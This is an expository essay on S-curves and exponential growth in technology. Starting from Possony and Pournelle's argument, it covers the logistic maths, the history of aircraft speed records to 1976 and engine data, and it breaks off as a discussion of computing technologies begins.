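# S-Curves and Exponentials in Technological Progress: Possony and Pournelle's Argument and AI

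## The claim that technologies grow along S-curves

An S-curve is a pattern of growth that starts slowly, speeds up, then slows and levels off near a maximum, so its graph over time looks like a stretched letter S. Epidemics and animal populations often grow this way. Engineers and economists apply the same curve to technology, both to the performance of machines (the speed of aircraft, the number of components on a chip) and to the spread of products among buyers. In exponential growth, a quantity grows by a constant factor in each unit of time, and its formula contains no maximum. An S-curve in its early stages looks almost exactly like exponential growth, so somebody who has watched a technology double in performance every two years for a decade cannot easily tell whether it will double five more times or has begun its last doubling.

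In *The Strategy of Technology* (1970), Stefan Possony and Jerry Pournelle argued to American military planners that most technologies improve along S-curves. They held that these curves look exponential until growth begins to slow, and that a long advance, such as the rise in aircraft speed, is a series of such curves. The question of whether exponential growth will continue now comes up mostly in discussions of artificial intelligence, because several measures of what AI systems can do have grown roughly exponentially.

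### The book and its purpose

Possony (1913–1995), born in Vienna, was an economist and military strategist who specialised in communist strategy and directed international studies at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. Accounts of his life credit him with conceiving the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Pournelle had worked in the aerospace industry and later became better known for his science fiction. Their co-author was Francis X. Kane, a US Air Force colonel. According to Isegoria's *The Strategy of Technology and Project Management* (2007), a blog post that reproduces passages from the book, the three wrote the original draft from 1968 to 1970 and then updated it over the years. The New York publisher Dunellen released the first edition in 1970 with the subtitle *Winning the Decisive War*. That edition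 names only Possony and Pournelle, but the version Pournelle later put online also names Kane.

The decisive war of the subtitle was the "Technological War", the authors' name for the contest in military technology between the United States and the Soviet Union. They wanted the United States to have an explicit strategy for winning it. They argued that a country with a technological lead should use it to build weapons so powerful and numerous that its opponents either give way or strain their economies paying for countermeasures. The American service academies, the Air War College and the National War College all required their students to read the book in the later part of the Cold War.

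Much of it concerns management. The passages that Isegoria reproduces compare the Apollo programme with the fighters and the B-1 bomber that grew out of a 1962 military planning exercise. Apollo's managers defined tasks narrowly, delegated authority and pursued several approaches to each critical problem in parallel, and the first crew landed on the Moon a little over eight years after President Kennedy started the programme. The aircraft went through repeated top-level reviews, took sixteen years or more from design to operation, and together cost more than Apollo. This comparison must come from a later revision, since it counts 100 B-1 bombers in service. The authors blame micromanagement for the aircraft's delays and cost. Apollo also had a single goal and a president's backing, so the comparison probably gives its managers somewhat too much credit.

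Whatever the cause, the effect of a delay that long depends heavily on where the technology is on its S-curve. Suppose the technology doubles in performance every four years. If engineers freeze a design at the start of a sixteen-year programme, it enters service four doublings behind, with one sixteenth of the performance a new design could offer. If the technology has already levelled off, the frozen design performs almost as well as a new one.

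### The parts of the argument

The argument about S-curves contains several claims, and one can accept some of them without the others:

- A technology's performance improves slowly at first, then faster, and then levels off.
- Before the inflection point, which is the moment of fastest absolute growth, the curve looks exponential.
- Once a technology levels off, a successor may start a new curve.
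- A planner must therefore know where on its curve a technology stands.

The claim that technologies grow along S-curves is empirical, and forecasters have largely adopted it. According to *6.3 Growth Models*, a section of a textbook on technology forecasting, exponential growth rarely lasts as long as it has in the semiconductor industry. Technological capabilities more commonly rise slowly, then almost exponentially, and then taper towards a limit, which may be physical, technological, economic or social. The section also notes that market penetration often follows a similar path, as does the weight of a growing corn plant. Market penetration has a ceiling known in advance, since the share of households that own a telephone cannot pass 100%, but no such ceiling is guaranteed for measures of performance such as the speed of an engine or the accuracy of a missile.

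An argument for an S-curve has to name a ceiling on the technology, or at least give a reason to expect one. Keller (2026) argues that AI cannot grow into a "singularity" because endless exponential growth is impossible, and he lists several brakes on technology: people can absorb new things only at a finite rate, new technologies cost a lot to create and market, and every technology has some upper limit. The first two brakes limit how fast a technology can advance but do not by themselves limit how far, so a technology held back only by them could improve steadily for a very long time. Only an upper limit produces the flat top of the S, and Keller labels that item as his own speculation.

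Possony and Pournelle's argument requires only the modest claim that a successor technology *may* take over. In computing, for example, the peak speed of the fastest computers grew by twelve powers of ten between 1965 and 2015, doubling about every 1.3 years (Denning 2017). Around 2000, chip designers ran into heat problems that kept clock rates from rising much beyond 3 gigahertz, but computing speed kept rising by other means. Forecasters call the line over the tops of such successive curves an envelope curve. A forecast that clock rates will level off can therefore come true decades before a forecast that computing speed will.

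In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and a later essay, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that whenever a technology approaches a barrier, somebody will invent a new technology that crosses it. He could cite many past examples, but they are a poor sample because such lists seldom include fields in which no successor arrived. A successor also needs somebody willing to pay for it. The weaker claim, that a new technology may cross the barrier, seems easier to defend.

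Possony and Pournelle advised countries to choose which technologies to push according to their goals and each technology's position on its curve. The reasoning can be inferred from the curve's shape. At the foot, spending produces knowledge but few usable weapons, and an impatient government will be tempted to cancel the work. On the steep part, each year of effort brings a large gain, so a country that holds back for a few years may face an opponent with weapons of a different class. Near the top, another billion brings an improvement of a few per cent, and the money would be better spent looking for a successor. A planner who mistakes the steep part for the top leaves the years of fastest progress to the enemy, while one who makes the opposite mistake spends heavily for little gain.

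All of this advice is sensible for a planner who knows where a technology is on its S-curve. But that position is a fraction of the ceiling, which the planner usually doesn't know. For mathematical reasons, data from the early years reveal fairly little about where the ceiling is.

### Exponential and logistic growth

The formula for exponential growth is

E(t) = E₀ · e^(rt)

Here E(t) is the quantity at time t, E₀ is its value at time 0, e is about 2.718, and r is the growth rate per unit of time. The doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 0.693 / r, where ln is the natural logarithm. It stays the same however large the quantity becomes. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal factors, exponential growth appears as a straight line.

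The standard formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

L(t) = K / (1 + A · e^(−rt)), with A = (K − L₀) / L₀

L(t) is again the quantity at time t, and L₀ is its value at time 0. K is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but does not pass. The quantity would grow at rate r if there were no ceiling. A measures how far below the ceiling the quantity starts, so a quantity that starts at a thousandth of its ceiling has A = 999.

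The formula is the solution of a simple equation for the speed of growth:

dL/dt = r · L · (1 − L/K)

The left side is the absolute growth per unit of time. On the right, r · L is what exponential growth would give, and the bracket is the share of the ceiling that remains free. An epidemic shows why such a bracket might appear. Each infected person keeps meeting others at the same rate, but as the disease spreads, more of those people have already had it, so the meetings produce fewer new cases. When almost nobody is immune, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. As the bracket shrinks towards 0, growth slows to a stop. The product L · (1 − L/K) is largest when L is half of K, so the inflection point of a logistic curve lies at half the ceiling.

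Suppose a quantity starts at 1, doubles yearly at first and has a ceiling of 1,000. Yearly doubling means e^(rt) equals 2^t, so the logistic value in year t is 1,000 / (1 + 999 / 2^t). The table shows these values alongside plain doubling.

| Year | Plain doubling | Logistic curve | Shortfall against doubling | Share of ceiling reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 0.7% | 0.8% |
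| 5 | 32 | 31 | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 20.3% | 20.4% |
| 9 | 512 | 339 | 33.8% | 33.9% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 50.6% | 50.6% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 97.0% | 97.0% |

The two columns of values are nearly identical for the first five years. By year 10 the logistic value is half the exponential one. Around then the logistic curve climbs almost in a straight line, by about 166 a year, and afterwards its gap to the ceiling roughly halves each year. By year 15 it has nearly stopped growing, while the exponential has passed thirty thousand. Keller describes the same sequence, in which growth first becomes linear and then slows as it approaches its limit.

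### How late the slowdown shows

The last two columns of the table agree almost perfectly because the percentage by which a logistic curve falls short of its early exponential is exactly the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached.

The proof takes a few lines. Long before the ceiling matters, the term A · e^(−rt) is much larger than 1, so one can drop the 1 in the denominator of the logistic formula. What remains is E(t) = (K/A) · e^(rt), and this is the curve's "own early exponential", the one that it hugs at the start. It follows that A · e^(−rt) = K/E. Putting this back into the full formula gives

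L = K / (1 + K/E) = K · E / (K + E)

Dividing by E gives L/E = K / (K + E), so the proportional shortfall is 1 − L/E = E / (K + E). Dividing the same expression for L by K instead gives L/K = E / (K + E). The two results are equal:

1 − L/E = L/K

(In the worked example the early exponential starts at 1,000/999, not at 1. The table compares the curve with plain doubling from 1, and so its last two columns can differ by up to a tenth of a percentage point.)

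A shortfall of 10% therefore appears only when the quantity reaches 10% of its ceiling. In the example this happens late in year 6, about three years before the inflection point. A 10% shortfall is also hard to see. With a doubling time of one year, the quantity reaches 10% of its ceiling about eight weeks later than the exponential would have. On a logarithmic chart that runs from 1 to 1,000, the gap between the two curves is about 1.5% of the chart's height, roughly the width of a thick line. Even at the inflection point, where absolute growth peaks, the curve is only one doubling time behind the exponential.

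This counts against the part of the original claim that, taken literally, says an S-curve looks exponential all the way up to its inflection point. By then the S-curve is only half as high as the exponential it first followed. Good data would show a bend earlier, from around a tenth of the ceiling. This is slightly good news for a planner who measures carefully, because growing from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it takes a little over three of the original doubling times, which leaves that long to react.

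The slowdown is harder to detect in real data than in the example, because an analyst has to estimate the early exponential from the same measurements that are supposed to reveal the bend. An analyst who refits the exponential every year will mistake part of the slowdown for a slightly longer doubling time. An alternative is to track the yearly growth factor, since the equation above shows that the growth rate also falls short of r by the fraction L/K. In the example, the factor is 1.94 from year 5 to year 6, 1.80 from year 7 to year 8 and 1.49 from year 9 to year 10. But a growth factor is the ratio of two uncertain measurements, so it is noisier than the level.

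It is even harder to estimate the height of the ceiling from early data. If the ceiling in the example were 10,000 rather than 1,000, the value in year 5 would be 31.9 instead of 31.0. With a ceiling of a million, it would be 32.0. Measurements with a 5% error cannot distinguish these cases, although the highest ceiling is a thousand times the lowest.

The million-high ceiling delays the inflection point only from about year 10 to about year 20, because ten doublings multiply the level by roughly a thousand. A forecaster can therefore be wrong by a factor of a thousand about how high a technology will go and still be only a decade off about when it will slow down, though for some plans a decade is a large error.

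The identity is also useful when no slowdown is visible. If growth is logistic, and the data are good enough to show that the quantity is within 10% of its early exponential, then the ceiling is at least ten times the present level. This is only a lower bound, and it depends on the assumption that growth is logistic.

The logistic curve is one of several formulas for S-shaped growth that *6.3 Growth Models* mentions, and the identity holds only for the logistic curve. The Gompertz curve, a common alternative, has a growth rate that falls from the beginning, so it bends on a logarithmic chart long before it nears its ceiling. Its inflection point comes at about 37% of the ceiling, compared with half for the logistic curve. Somebody who assumed a logistic curve would mistake this early bend for a sign that the ceiling was close.

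Other processes give no warning that they are about to reach a limit. In *The AI Bottle*, Toback (2026) retells an illustration by the physicist Albert Bartlett, who spent decades warning that people do not understand the exponential function. Bacteria in a bottle double in number every minute, and the bottle is full at noon. At 11:55 they fill only 1/32 of it, so it is still 97% empty. Toback asks where AI will fill its bottle, and how anyone could tell in time. The limit is harder to foresee here than on a logistic curve, because the bacteria multiply at full speed until the last minute. Even a perfect record of their numbers up to 11:55 would not show when the bottle will be full, which can be predicted only by measuring the bottle.

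### Three statements that people confuse

People arguing about technological growth conflate the claims that no growth lasts forever, that a particular trend will end, and that it will end soon. The second and third claims each need evidence that the previous claim does not provide.

Nothing that uses matter, energy or money can grow forever, because the supply of each is finite. The usual illustration, which Keller also uses, is the story of the inventor of chess, who asks his king for one grain on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The sixty-fourth square alone requires about nine billion billion grains, more than any kingdom has. The conclusion that growth must end is certain but has little content, because it doesn't establish how high the limit is, when growth will reach it or what shape the curve will take. Growth may level off gradually along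 an S-curve, stop abruptly like that of the bacteria in the bottle, or overshoot the limit and collapse.

A trend that cannot last forever must end at some time. But people who argue that "this trend will end" mean that it will end before it reaches some level that matters to the dispute, such as a speed, a cost or a degree of skill. To support that claim, they need to show that there is a limit below that level and give a reason to think that no successor technology will raise it. The finiteness of the universe is not enough to establish either point, because a technology might pass every level that anyone cares about and still be well within the limits set by physics.

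To claim that a trend will end soon, one must also estimate how far the present level, L, is from the ceiling, K. The number of doublings left is log₂(K/L), the power to which one must raise 2 to get K/L. If the ceiling is a thousand times higher than today's level, about ten doublings remain; if it is a million times higher, about twenty. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives a rough date for the end of the trend. The date is only rough because a logistic curve starts to slow a few doublings before the ceiling, the doubling time may change, and the money may run out while the ceiling is still far off.

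Frase (2011), in *The Perils of Extrapolation*, cites a passage by the science-fiction writer Charles Stross that supplies the missing steps. Stross considers the growth in the number of components on a chip. He reasons that nobody is likely to build a circuit with more components than atoms, so he expects the growth to stop at about the time engineers reach the nanoscale. He may be wrong about where the practical limit lies, but his argument has the correct form because he identifies what is growing, what will stop it, and how far away the limit is.

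*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about AI forecasts, accepts that "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" (S-curves), but objects that growth need not level off just when somebody happens to be analysing the trend. It argues that anyone who predicts that it will should have a model of the process behind the curve. For an epidemic, such a model can predict when cases will peak from how quickly the disease spreads, how likely patients are to recover and how many people are still susceptible. Models of most technologies are poorer, and forecasters have often placed ceilings far too low.

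Even a good model can mislead if it omits the limit that takes effect first. A biologist may calculate that a bacterial culture has enough food to grow for six hours, then see growth falter after three because the bacteria's waste is poisoning them. A technological trend can likewise end earlier than a careful calculation suggests because of a limit the forecaster did not consider, or later because of an unforeseen successor technology.

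The opposite mistake is to conclude that a trend will not bend because it has not bent yet. Frase recounts that transport seemed to be improving exponentially in the mid-twentieth century, and that futurists and science-fiction writers of the 1950s assumed the trend would continue and predicted flying cars and voyages to other planets. Progress in transport then levelled off, and the large advances came in communications, which those forecasts had mostly left out.

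## Aircraft speed from 1903 to 1976

Possony and Pournelle used aircraft speed as their example of a long advance made up of several S-curves, and Scott Alexander returned to it in Astral Codex Ten in 2026. The data are unusually good because the Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI), which certifies aviation records, ratified its first speed record in 1906 and imposes strict rules. The pilot who set the 1976 record explains in FAI's *Eldon Joersz* (2016) that he had to fly a 25-kilometre course in both directions, leaving it each time within 150 feet of his entry height. The record is the average of the two speeds, which largely cancels out the wind.

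The official list omits fast uncertified flights. The Wright brothers flew at about 61 km/h in October 1905, a year before the first official record of 41 km/h, and a German rocket aircraft secretly reached 1,004 km/h in 1941. The table gives a selection of official records. Its last column shows the doubling time, calculated from the average growth since the previous row. Afterburners, which appear in the table from 1955 on, burn extra fuel in a jet engine's exhaust.

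| Date | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) | Doubling time since row above (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Piston | 41 | – |
| Sep 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | Piston | 204 | 3.0 |
| Nov 1923 | Curtiss R2C-1 | Piston | 429 | 9.4 |
| Oct 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | Piston | 709 | 15 |
| Apr 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston | 755 | 50 |
| Nov 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Turbojet | 976 | 18 |
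| Aug 1955 | F-100C Super Sabre | Turbojet, afterburner | 1,323 | 22 |
| Mar 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Turbojet, afterburner | 1,822 | 1.2 |
| May 1958 | YF-104A Starfighter | Turbojet, afterburner | 2,260 | 7.0 |
| May 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Turbojet, afterburner | 3,332 | 12 |
| Jul 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Turbojet, afterburner | 3,530 | 135 |

From 1913 to 1939 the speed record rose 3.7-fold, with a doubling time of 13.5 years. From 1939 to 1965 it rose 4.4-fold, with a doubling time of 12.1 years. Growth between those dates was very uneven, but comparing only the three dates averages out the variation and makes the half-century look like one steady exponential. The growth rate for piston aircraft fell from the beginning, which is more like a Gompertz curve than a logistic one. The first jets improved slowly for a decade, and then the record rose by 70% in under three years.

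### Extending the trend to 2026

If the record had kept doubling every 12.1 years after 1965, it would now be about 108,000 km/h. At the slower pre-war doubling rate, it would be about 76,000 km/h. The record is still 3,530 km/h, roughly a thirtieth of the higher projection. Nobody has beaten it, and FAI's *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*, the official file on the 1976 flight, now lists it as retired only because FAI changed its rules.

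The extrapolated record would also have passed the speed of a satellite in low orbit, about 28,000 km/h, around 2002. Above that speed, an aircraft has to push itself downwards to stay at the same height, because gravity alone no longer bends its path enough to follow the curve of the Earth. At 108,000 km/h, the downward push would have to be about thirteen times the aircraft's weight. So anybody in 1965 could have known that the trend would end by the early 2000s at the latest. That limit would have been little help to an aircraft designer, though, because the record stopped at an eighth of orbital speed.

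The coming slowdown was not visible in the data either. Extending the 1913–1939 trend to May 1965 gives a record of about 2,860 km/h, and the YF-12A beat that by 16%. If growth had been logistic, a record with no visible shortfall from the trend would still have been below a tenth of its ceiling, which puts the ceiling above 33,000 km/h. The record has risen by 6% since May 1965.

By 1976, aircraft speed was 44% below the 1939–1965 trend. The logistic identity would then have put the ceiling at about 8,000 km/h, with more than half of the climb still to come. That estimate was wrong because aircraft speed didn't follow a logistic curve. It stopped rising much more abruptly, rather as the bacteria in the bottle stop multiplying.

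### The propeller's limit

The tip of a propeller blade moves forwards with the aircraft while it also goes round, so it moves through the air faster than the aircraft does. The two motions are at right angles, which gives

(tip speed)² = (forward speed)² + (rotational speed)²

Near the ground, sound travels at about 1,225 km/h. At the Me 209's 755 km/h, the propeller tips can rotate at up to about 965 km/h before they reach the speed of sound. At 1,100 km/h, they can rotate at only about 540 km/h. Tips that move faster than sound create shock waves, which add drag to the blades and waste engine power. In *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry*, a study for NASA, Rosenberg, Thompson and Belsley (1978) place the fall in thrust at Mach 0.65 to 0.75, where the Mach number is the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound in the surrounding air. The Me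 209 had already reached about Mach 0.62.

Ordinary drag had been slowing progress long before that. Well below the speed of sound, drag grows with the square of speed, and the power needed to overcome it grows with the cube. Flying twice as fast therefore takes about eight times the power unless designers further streamline the aircraft, and a more powerful engine usually weighs more.

Later attempts suggest that propeller aircraft did have a speed ceiling. The Me 209 held the record for piston aircraft until 1969. In 2017 a modified P-51 Mustang reached 855 km/h, 13% faster than the Me 209 had flown 78 years earlier. Driving the propellers with turbines instead of piston engines added little more speed. The Tupolev Tu-114, a Soviet airliner of this type, reached 877 km/h in 1960.

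### How jets escaped it

A turbojet takes air into a duct, compresses it with rotating blades, burns fuel in it and pushes the aircraft forward with the exhaust. The exhaust also turns a turbine, which drives the compressor. Because the blades sit inside a duct, the front of the duct can slow the air before it reaches them. According to *SR-71 Propulsion System*, the SR-71's inlet had to slow the air from over three times the speed of sound to about 0.4 times, and it needed moving parts because no fixed shape could do this at every speed. Forward speed also helps a jet, up to a point, because the oncoming air arrives partly compressed.

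The engine alone was not enough, because shock waves also form on the wings near the speed of sound. Sweeping the wings back delays them. Rosenberg and colleagues describe jets and swept wings as complementary, because propeller aircraft were too slow to benefit much from swept wings and straight wings kept jets from using much of their speed. They consider it luck that the two arrived at about the same time. Nobody had yet suggested sweeping the wings to delay drag when somebody first conceived of a jet engine.

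War also helped the jet arrive on time, because governments were desperate for faster aircraft. Perry (1967), in *Innovation and Military Requirements*, compared the turbojet with the variable-sweep wing, which pilots can swing back for fast flight. Both had obvious defects when first demonstrated. Work on the turbojet's defects began immediately, because air forces were at war and had no equally attractive way to make aircraft faster. The variable-sweep wing first flew in peacetime, when other wing designs looked good enough, and several early projects lapsed even though the idea worked. Two cases cannot establish a general rule, but they make it hard to believe that a successor arrives automatically whenever an old technology levels off.

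### The heat limit and the SR-71's engine

Above about Mach 2, heat becomes a serious obstacle. Air that an aircraft brings to a stop relative to itself warms up according to the formula

T₀ = T · (1 + 0.2 · M²)

Here T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins, M is the Mach number, and T₀ is the temperature of the stopped air. At the SR-71's record height of about 24,600 metres, the surrounding air is normally about 221 kelvins, or −52 °C. At Mach 3.29, the formula gives a stopped-air temperature of about 426 °C.

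This matches what Joersz told FAI. The SR-71 could fly faster than its design speed of Mach 3.2 as long as the air at the compressor stayed below 427 °C. On the record flight, the air reached that temperature at about Mach 3.29, so the engines' temperature limit determined the official speed record. Joersz and his crewmate had privately hoped for 2,200 miles per hour and missed it by about 7.

Doubling the speed again would have been much harder than the previous doubling. At Mach 6.6 the formula gives almost 1,900 °C. Real air would be somewhat cooler, because it absorbs more energy per degree at such temperatures, but still hot enough to melt steel.

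Even at Mach 3, the airframe was difficult to build. As *Invention & Technology*'s "The Closing of the Aviation Frontier" recounts, parts of the SR-71 exceeded 600 °F (about 316 °C), too hot for aluminium, so Lockheed built it from titanium. Early samples were so brittle that they broke when they fell off a desk, and a drill bit wore out after seventeen holes. Panels welded in summer fell apart until somebody worked out that Lockheed was washing them with city water, which had more chlorine in summer.

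The SR-71's engine, the Pratt & Whitney J58, was an afterburning turbojet and is listed as one in the official record file. Its compressor and turbine kept turning at every speed. Popular accounts often say that the SR-71 had ramjets, or engines that turned into ramjets, but a ramjet has no compressor or turbine and relies entirely on its forward speed to compress the air.

The confusion is understandable. Abernethy (2004), the engineer who solved the J58's main problem, recalls in his talk *More Never Told Tales of Pratt & Whitney* that the original design would have failed at about Mach 2.5. The pressure at the exhaust would have fallen to that at the inlet, the airflow through the compressor would have broken down, and the afterburner's lining would have melted for lack of cool air. In 1958 he proposed taking some air from partway through the compressor and sending it around the rest of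 the engine to the afterburner. This change, made with six large pipes, cooled the afterburner and raised the engine's net thrust by 19%.

Abernethy says that this made the engine a "partial ramjet", which is a fair description as long as the word "partial" is included. At cruising speed, the inlet and exhaust nozzle accounted for more than four fifths of the thrust, and the turbojet between them for less than a fifth. The turbojet contributed less as the aircraft flew faster, which helps explain why this line of engines had little speed left to gain.

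### Rockets, airliners and the cost of a seat

Speeds outside the official record follow a different curve. Rocket aircraft carry their own oxygen and need no compressor, so the limit that stopped the SR-71 does not apply to them. Their top speed rose from 1,004 km/h in 1941 to 7,274 km/h in 1967, when the American X-15 set what is still the record for a crewed, powered aeroplane. It doubled about every nine years and then also stopped rising. If spacecraft count, people reached orbital speed in 1961, some forty years earlier than the trend in jet speeds would have predicted. In 2004 the X-43A, an uncrewed American test vehicle, flew at 10,870 km/h on an engine that took its oxygen from the air, after a rocket had brought it up to speed.

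Airliner speeds levelled off much lower. The Boeing 247 of 1933 cruised at 180 miles per hour (290 km/h), and the Boeing 747 of the early 1970s at about 580 miles per hour (930 km/h), just below the speed of sound. Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, flew at about twice the speed of sound, but ordinary airliners remained subsonic.

Airlines earn money by moving seats, however, so Rosenberg and colleagues measured seats multiplied by cruising speed. They put the rise at twenty-fold in the forty years after 1933, which seems too low. The Boeing 247 had ten seats and provided 1,800 seat-miles an hour, while a Boeing 747 with 374 seats provides about 217,000, or 120 times as many. That is a doubling every five to six years. Most of the increase came from larger aircraft, and wide-bodied jets like the 747 continued the trend with almost no gain in speed.

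After adjusting for inflation, the cost of flying a seat for one mile fell from 13.40 cents in 1928 to 0.93 cents in 1968, halving about every ten years. The first jet airliner, the British Comet of 1952, was a partial exception. It was much faster than its rivals and started a new curve in speed, but it cost far more per seat. The Boeing 707, which entered service a few years later, was better on both speed and cost.

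Both measures rose or fell fairly smoothly from one generation of airliners to the next, even though the technology changed abruptly. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest this is because airlines don't buy a new type of aircraft until it is clearly better than the old one. A new technology's poor early years therefore hardly appear in the data. This would make the envelope curve of many technologies look smoother than the underlying development.

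### RAND's study of turbine engines

*Measuring Technological Change* (Alexander and Nelson, 1972) provides good evidence against the explanation that speed stopped rising because engine builders had run out of ideas. Alexander and Nelson worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, and wanted a measure of progress that didn't depend on a single number such as thrust. An engineer can usually get more thrust by accepting more weight or higher fuel consumption, so the trend in any single property partly reflects what customers asked for.

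They collected data on the first model of each American turbine engine to pass the military's qualification test over about thirty years. Then they fitted an equation that predicts the date of an engine from its properties:

date = −1187.5 + 156 ln(temperature) + 18.8 ln(thrust) − 26.5 ln(weight) − 20.6 ln(fuel use) + 11.7 ln(pressure) + 13.0 · (1 for engines that drive a shaft or propeller, otherwise 0)

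The date is the number of quarter-years since the end of 1942. Temperature is measured where the hot gas enters the turbine, fuel use is per unit of thrust, and pressure is the maximum pressure of oncoming air the engine is built to withstand. If two engines differ only in that one has a 10% higher turbine temperature, the equation predicts a date about 3.7 years later for that engine. If they differ only in that one weighs half as much, it predicts a date about 4.6 years later for the lighter one. An engine that appeared well before its predicted date was ahead of its time. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in the dates.

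Alexander and Nelson concluded that the rate of advance had been "fairly constant". Because the equation uses logarithms, a constant rate means exponential improvement. The equation assumes a steady rate, so fitting it to separate periods gives more informative evidence. They could not distinguish the equations fitted to the earlier and later halves of the engines. When they divided the engines into thirds, the latest third showed slightly faster progress, but the difference was barely significant.

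They also compared new engines with upgraded versions of existing ones. In nine cases out of ten, the upgrades improved more slowly than new designs, since engineers cannot easily add a new technique to an engine whose main parts are already fixed. This fits the idea of successive S-curves on a small scale, in which improvement slows within each design but keeps its pace across the series as a whole.

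Engines were still improving as fast as ever around 1970, a few years after the speed record had almost stopped rising, so engine technology in general was not exhausted. Engines were becoming lighter and more economical as well as hotter. This doesn't show that a Mach 4 turbojet was possible, because the RAND index covers engines in general and a hard limit at very high speed would hardly affect it.

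### Why the record stopped

Physics made each further gain in speed more expensive. The X-15 and the X-43A show that flight at two or three times the SR-71's speed is possible, but the X-15 had to be dropped from a bomber in flight, and its engine ran for only a minute or two at a time. A faster aircraft that could take off from a runway and cruise would have needed a new kind of engine and an airframe that could survive the heat. It would also have needed a buyer willing to pay for it, and by the 1960s the likely buyers were losing interest.

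Missiles took over much of the bombers' work. The American B-70 bomber was meant to fly to targets in the Soviet Union at Mach 3. According to Invention & Technology, the White House cut the programme from a fleet of 62 to a prototype in 1959, largely because President Eisenhower's budget director preferred to spend the money on missiles. In 1960 a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane at about the B-70's planned altitude. Later American bombers flew low to avoid radar, and great speed was less useful at low altitude.

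Fighters had a similar fate. Lockheed's YF-12A, the interceptor that set the 1965 record, could shoot down a drone bomber from 120 miles away while flying at Mach 3.2. Congress funded its production, but Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, refused to spend the money because he thought slower and cheaper interceptors were good enough against Soviet bombers. He then had the tools for building it cut up and sold as scrap for seven and a half cents a pound. Satellites took over much of the SR-71's work of photographing other countries, although the aircraft stayed in service until 1998.

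Noise mattered mainly for airliners. A supersonic aircraft drags a shock wave along the ground, which people hear as a loud bang. The chairman of American Airlines pointed out that one night flight from New York to California would wake ten million people. In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted by 215 to 204 to stop funding Boeing's supersonic airliner, after a campaign against its noise, pollution and cost. Abernethy says the project also failed because Boeing changed the aircraft's shape after choosing an engine that suited the old one. He is not a neutral source, since he had worked on the losing engine, but a badly matched engine would have made the airliner's economics even worse.

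The vote was so close that the airliner might easily have survived 1971, but its survival probably would not have changed the long-run trend. Concorde was built with heavy support from the British and French governments, and it lost money.

The B-70, the interceptor and Boeing's airliner had all been cancelled by 1973, when the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land and the oil embargo drove up the price of fuel. The ban and the fuel price therefore cannot have caused the original halt, though they may well have prevented a revival. Fuel did affect the 1976 record in a small way. Joersz told FAI that the Air Force had considered flying an SR-71 around the world but decided that burning so much fuel during a shortage would look unwise.

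The most likely explanation is therefore that the cost of more speed was rising steeply just as missiles, satellites and slower aircraft became good enough substitutes. Neither cause seems sufficient alone. Governments paid for much harder projects than a Mach 4 aircraft in the 1960s, including the Moon landings, and might have paid for one if they had needed it. If extra speed had been cheap, air forces would probably have taken it even without a pressing need.

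### What people expected at the time

Test pilots first passed Mach 2 in 1953 and Mach 3 in 1956. By then, fighters were about one Mach number faster than in 1953. The Air Force had just ordered the X-15, which was to exceed Mach 6, and the Republic company was developing a fighter for Mach 3.7. Invention & Technology says that there was "every reason to expect this pace to continue".

Air Force officials wanted the successor to the subsonic B-52 bomber to serve from about 1965 to 1975 and then give way to something still more advanced, but the B-52 is still flying. People who planned for faster and faster aircraft had reason to expect them, since the trend had held for fifty years and aircraft that would continue it were already on the drawing board.

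But orders for new aircraft were a better guide to future speeds than past speeds were. The Air Force began cancelling fast aircraft in August 1957, when spending on missiles was straining its budget. According to Abernethy, Lockheed secured the money for the SR-71's family of aircraft in April 1959, and that family set both of the official records after 1962. The curve kept rising for years because of that 1959 decision, while the projects that should have continued it were disappearing.

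Some people also doubted that a supersonic airliner would make money. The programme's manager expected the government to recover its money by the 300th sale and to make a billion dollars' profit by the 500th. But Senators William Proxmire and Gaylord Nelson argued throughout the 1960s that if the business was so promising, Boeing could borrow from a bank. Their argument was about demand, which turned out to be more useful to study than aerodynamics.

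Carl Feynman (1997), in *thechnology*, a message to an internet mailing list, wrote that commercial air transport had improved exponentially until 1970 and that nobody at the time knew progress was over. Michael Lorrey blamed the oil embargo and the ban on supersonic flights over land rather than technology. Feynman replied that the cause made no difference to a forecaster, because exponentials often end at barriers that nobody expected. He was right about that, though the two senators are exceptions to his "nobody", and whether improvement ended in 1970 depends on the measure, since costs per seat kept falling. In the same message he suggested that Intel's Pentium processors might be stuck at 500 megahertz for decades because faster ones would cost too much to make, but Intel was selling a 1,000-megahertz Pentium less than three years later.

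## Computer chips and the succession of technologies

Processor speeds did stall as Feynman had suggested, but only in 2004, at nearly 4 gigahertz, more than seven times the speed he had in mind. Computing as a whole kept improving, as it had through several earlier changes of technology. Computing is probably the best evidence for Possony and Pournelle's idea of a long advance made up of S-curves, because new technologies kept replacing old ones for a century.

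### From relays to integrated circuits

A digital computer is made of many switches that turn one another on and off, so its speed depends on how fast they switch and how many its builders can afford. In *The future of accelerating intelligence*, Kurzweil (2002) counts five computing technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

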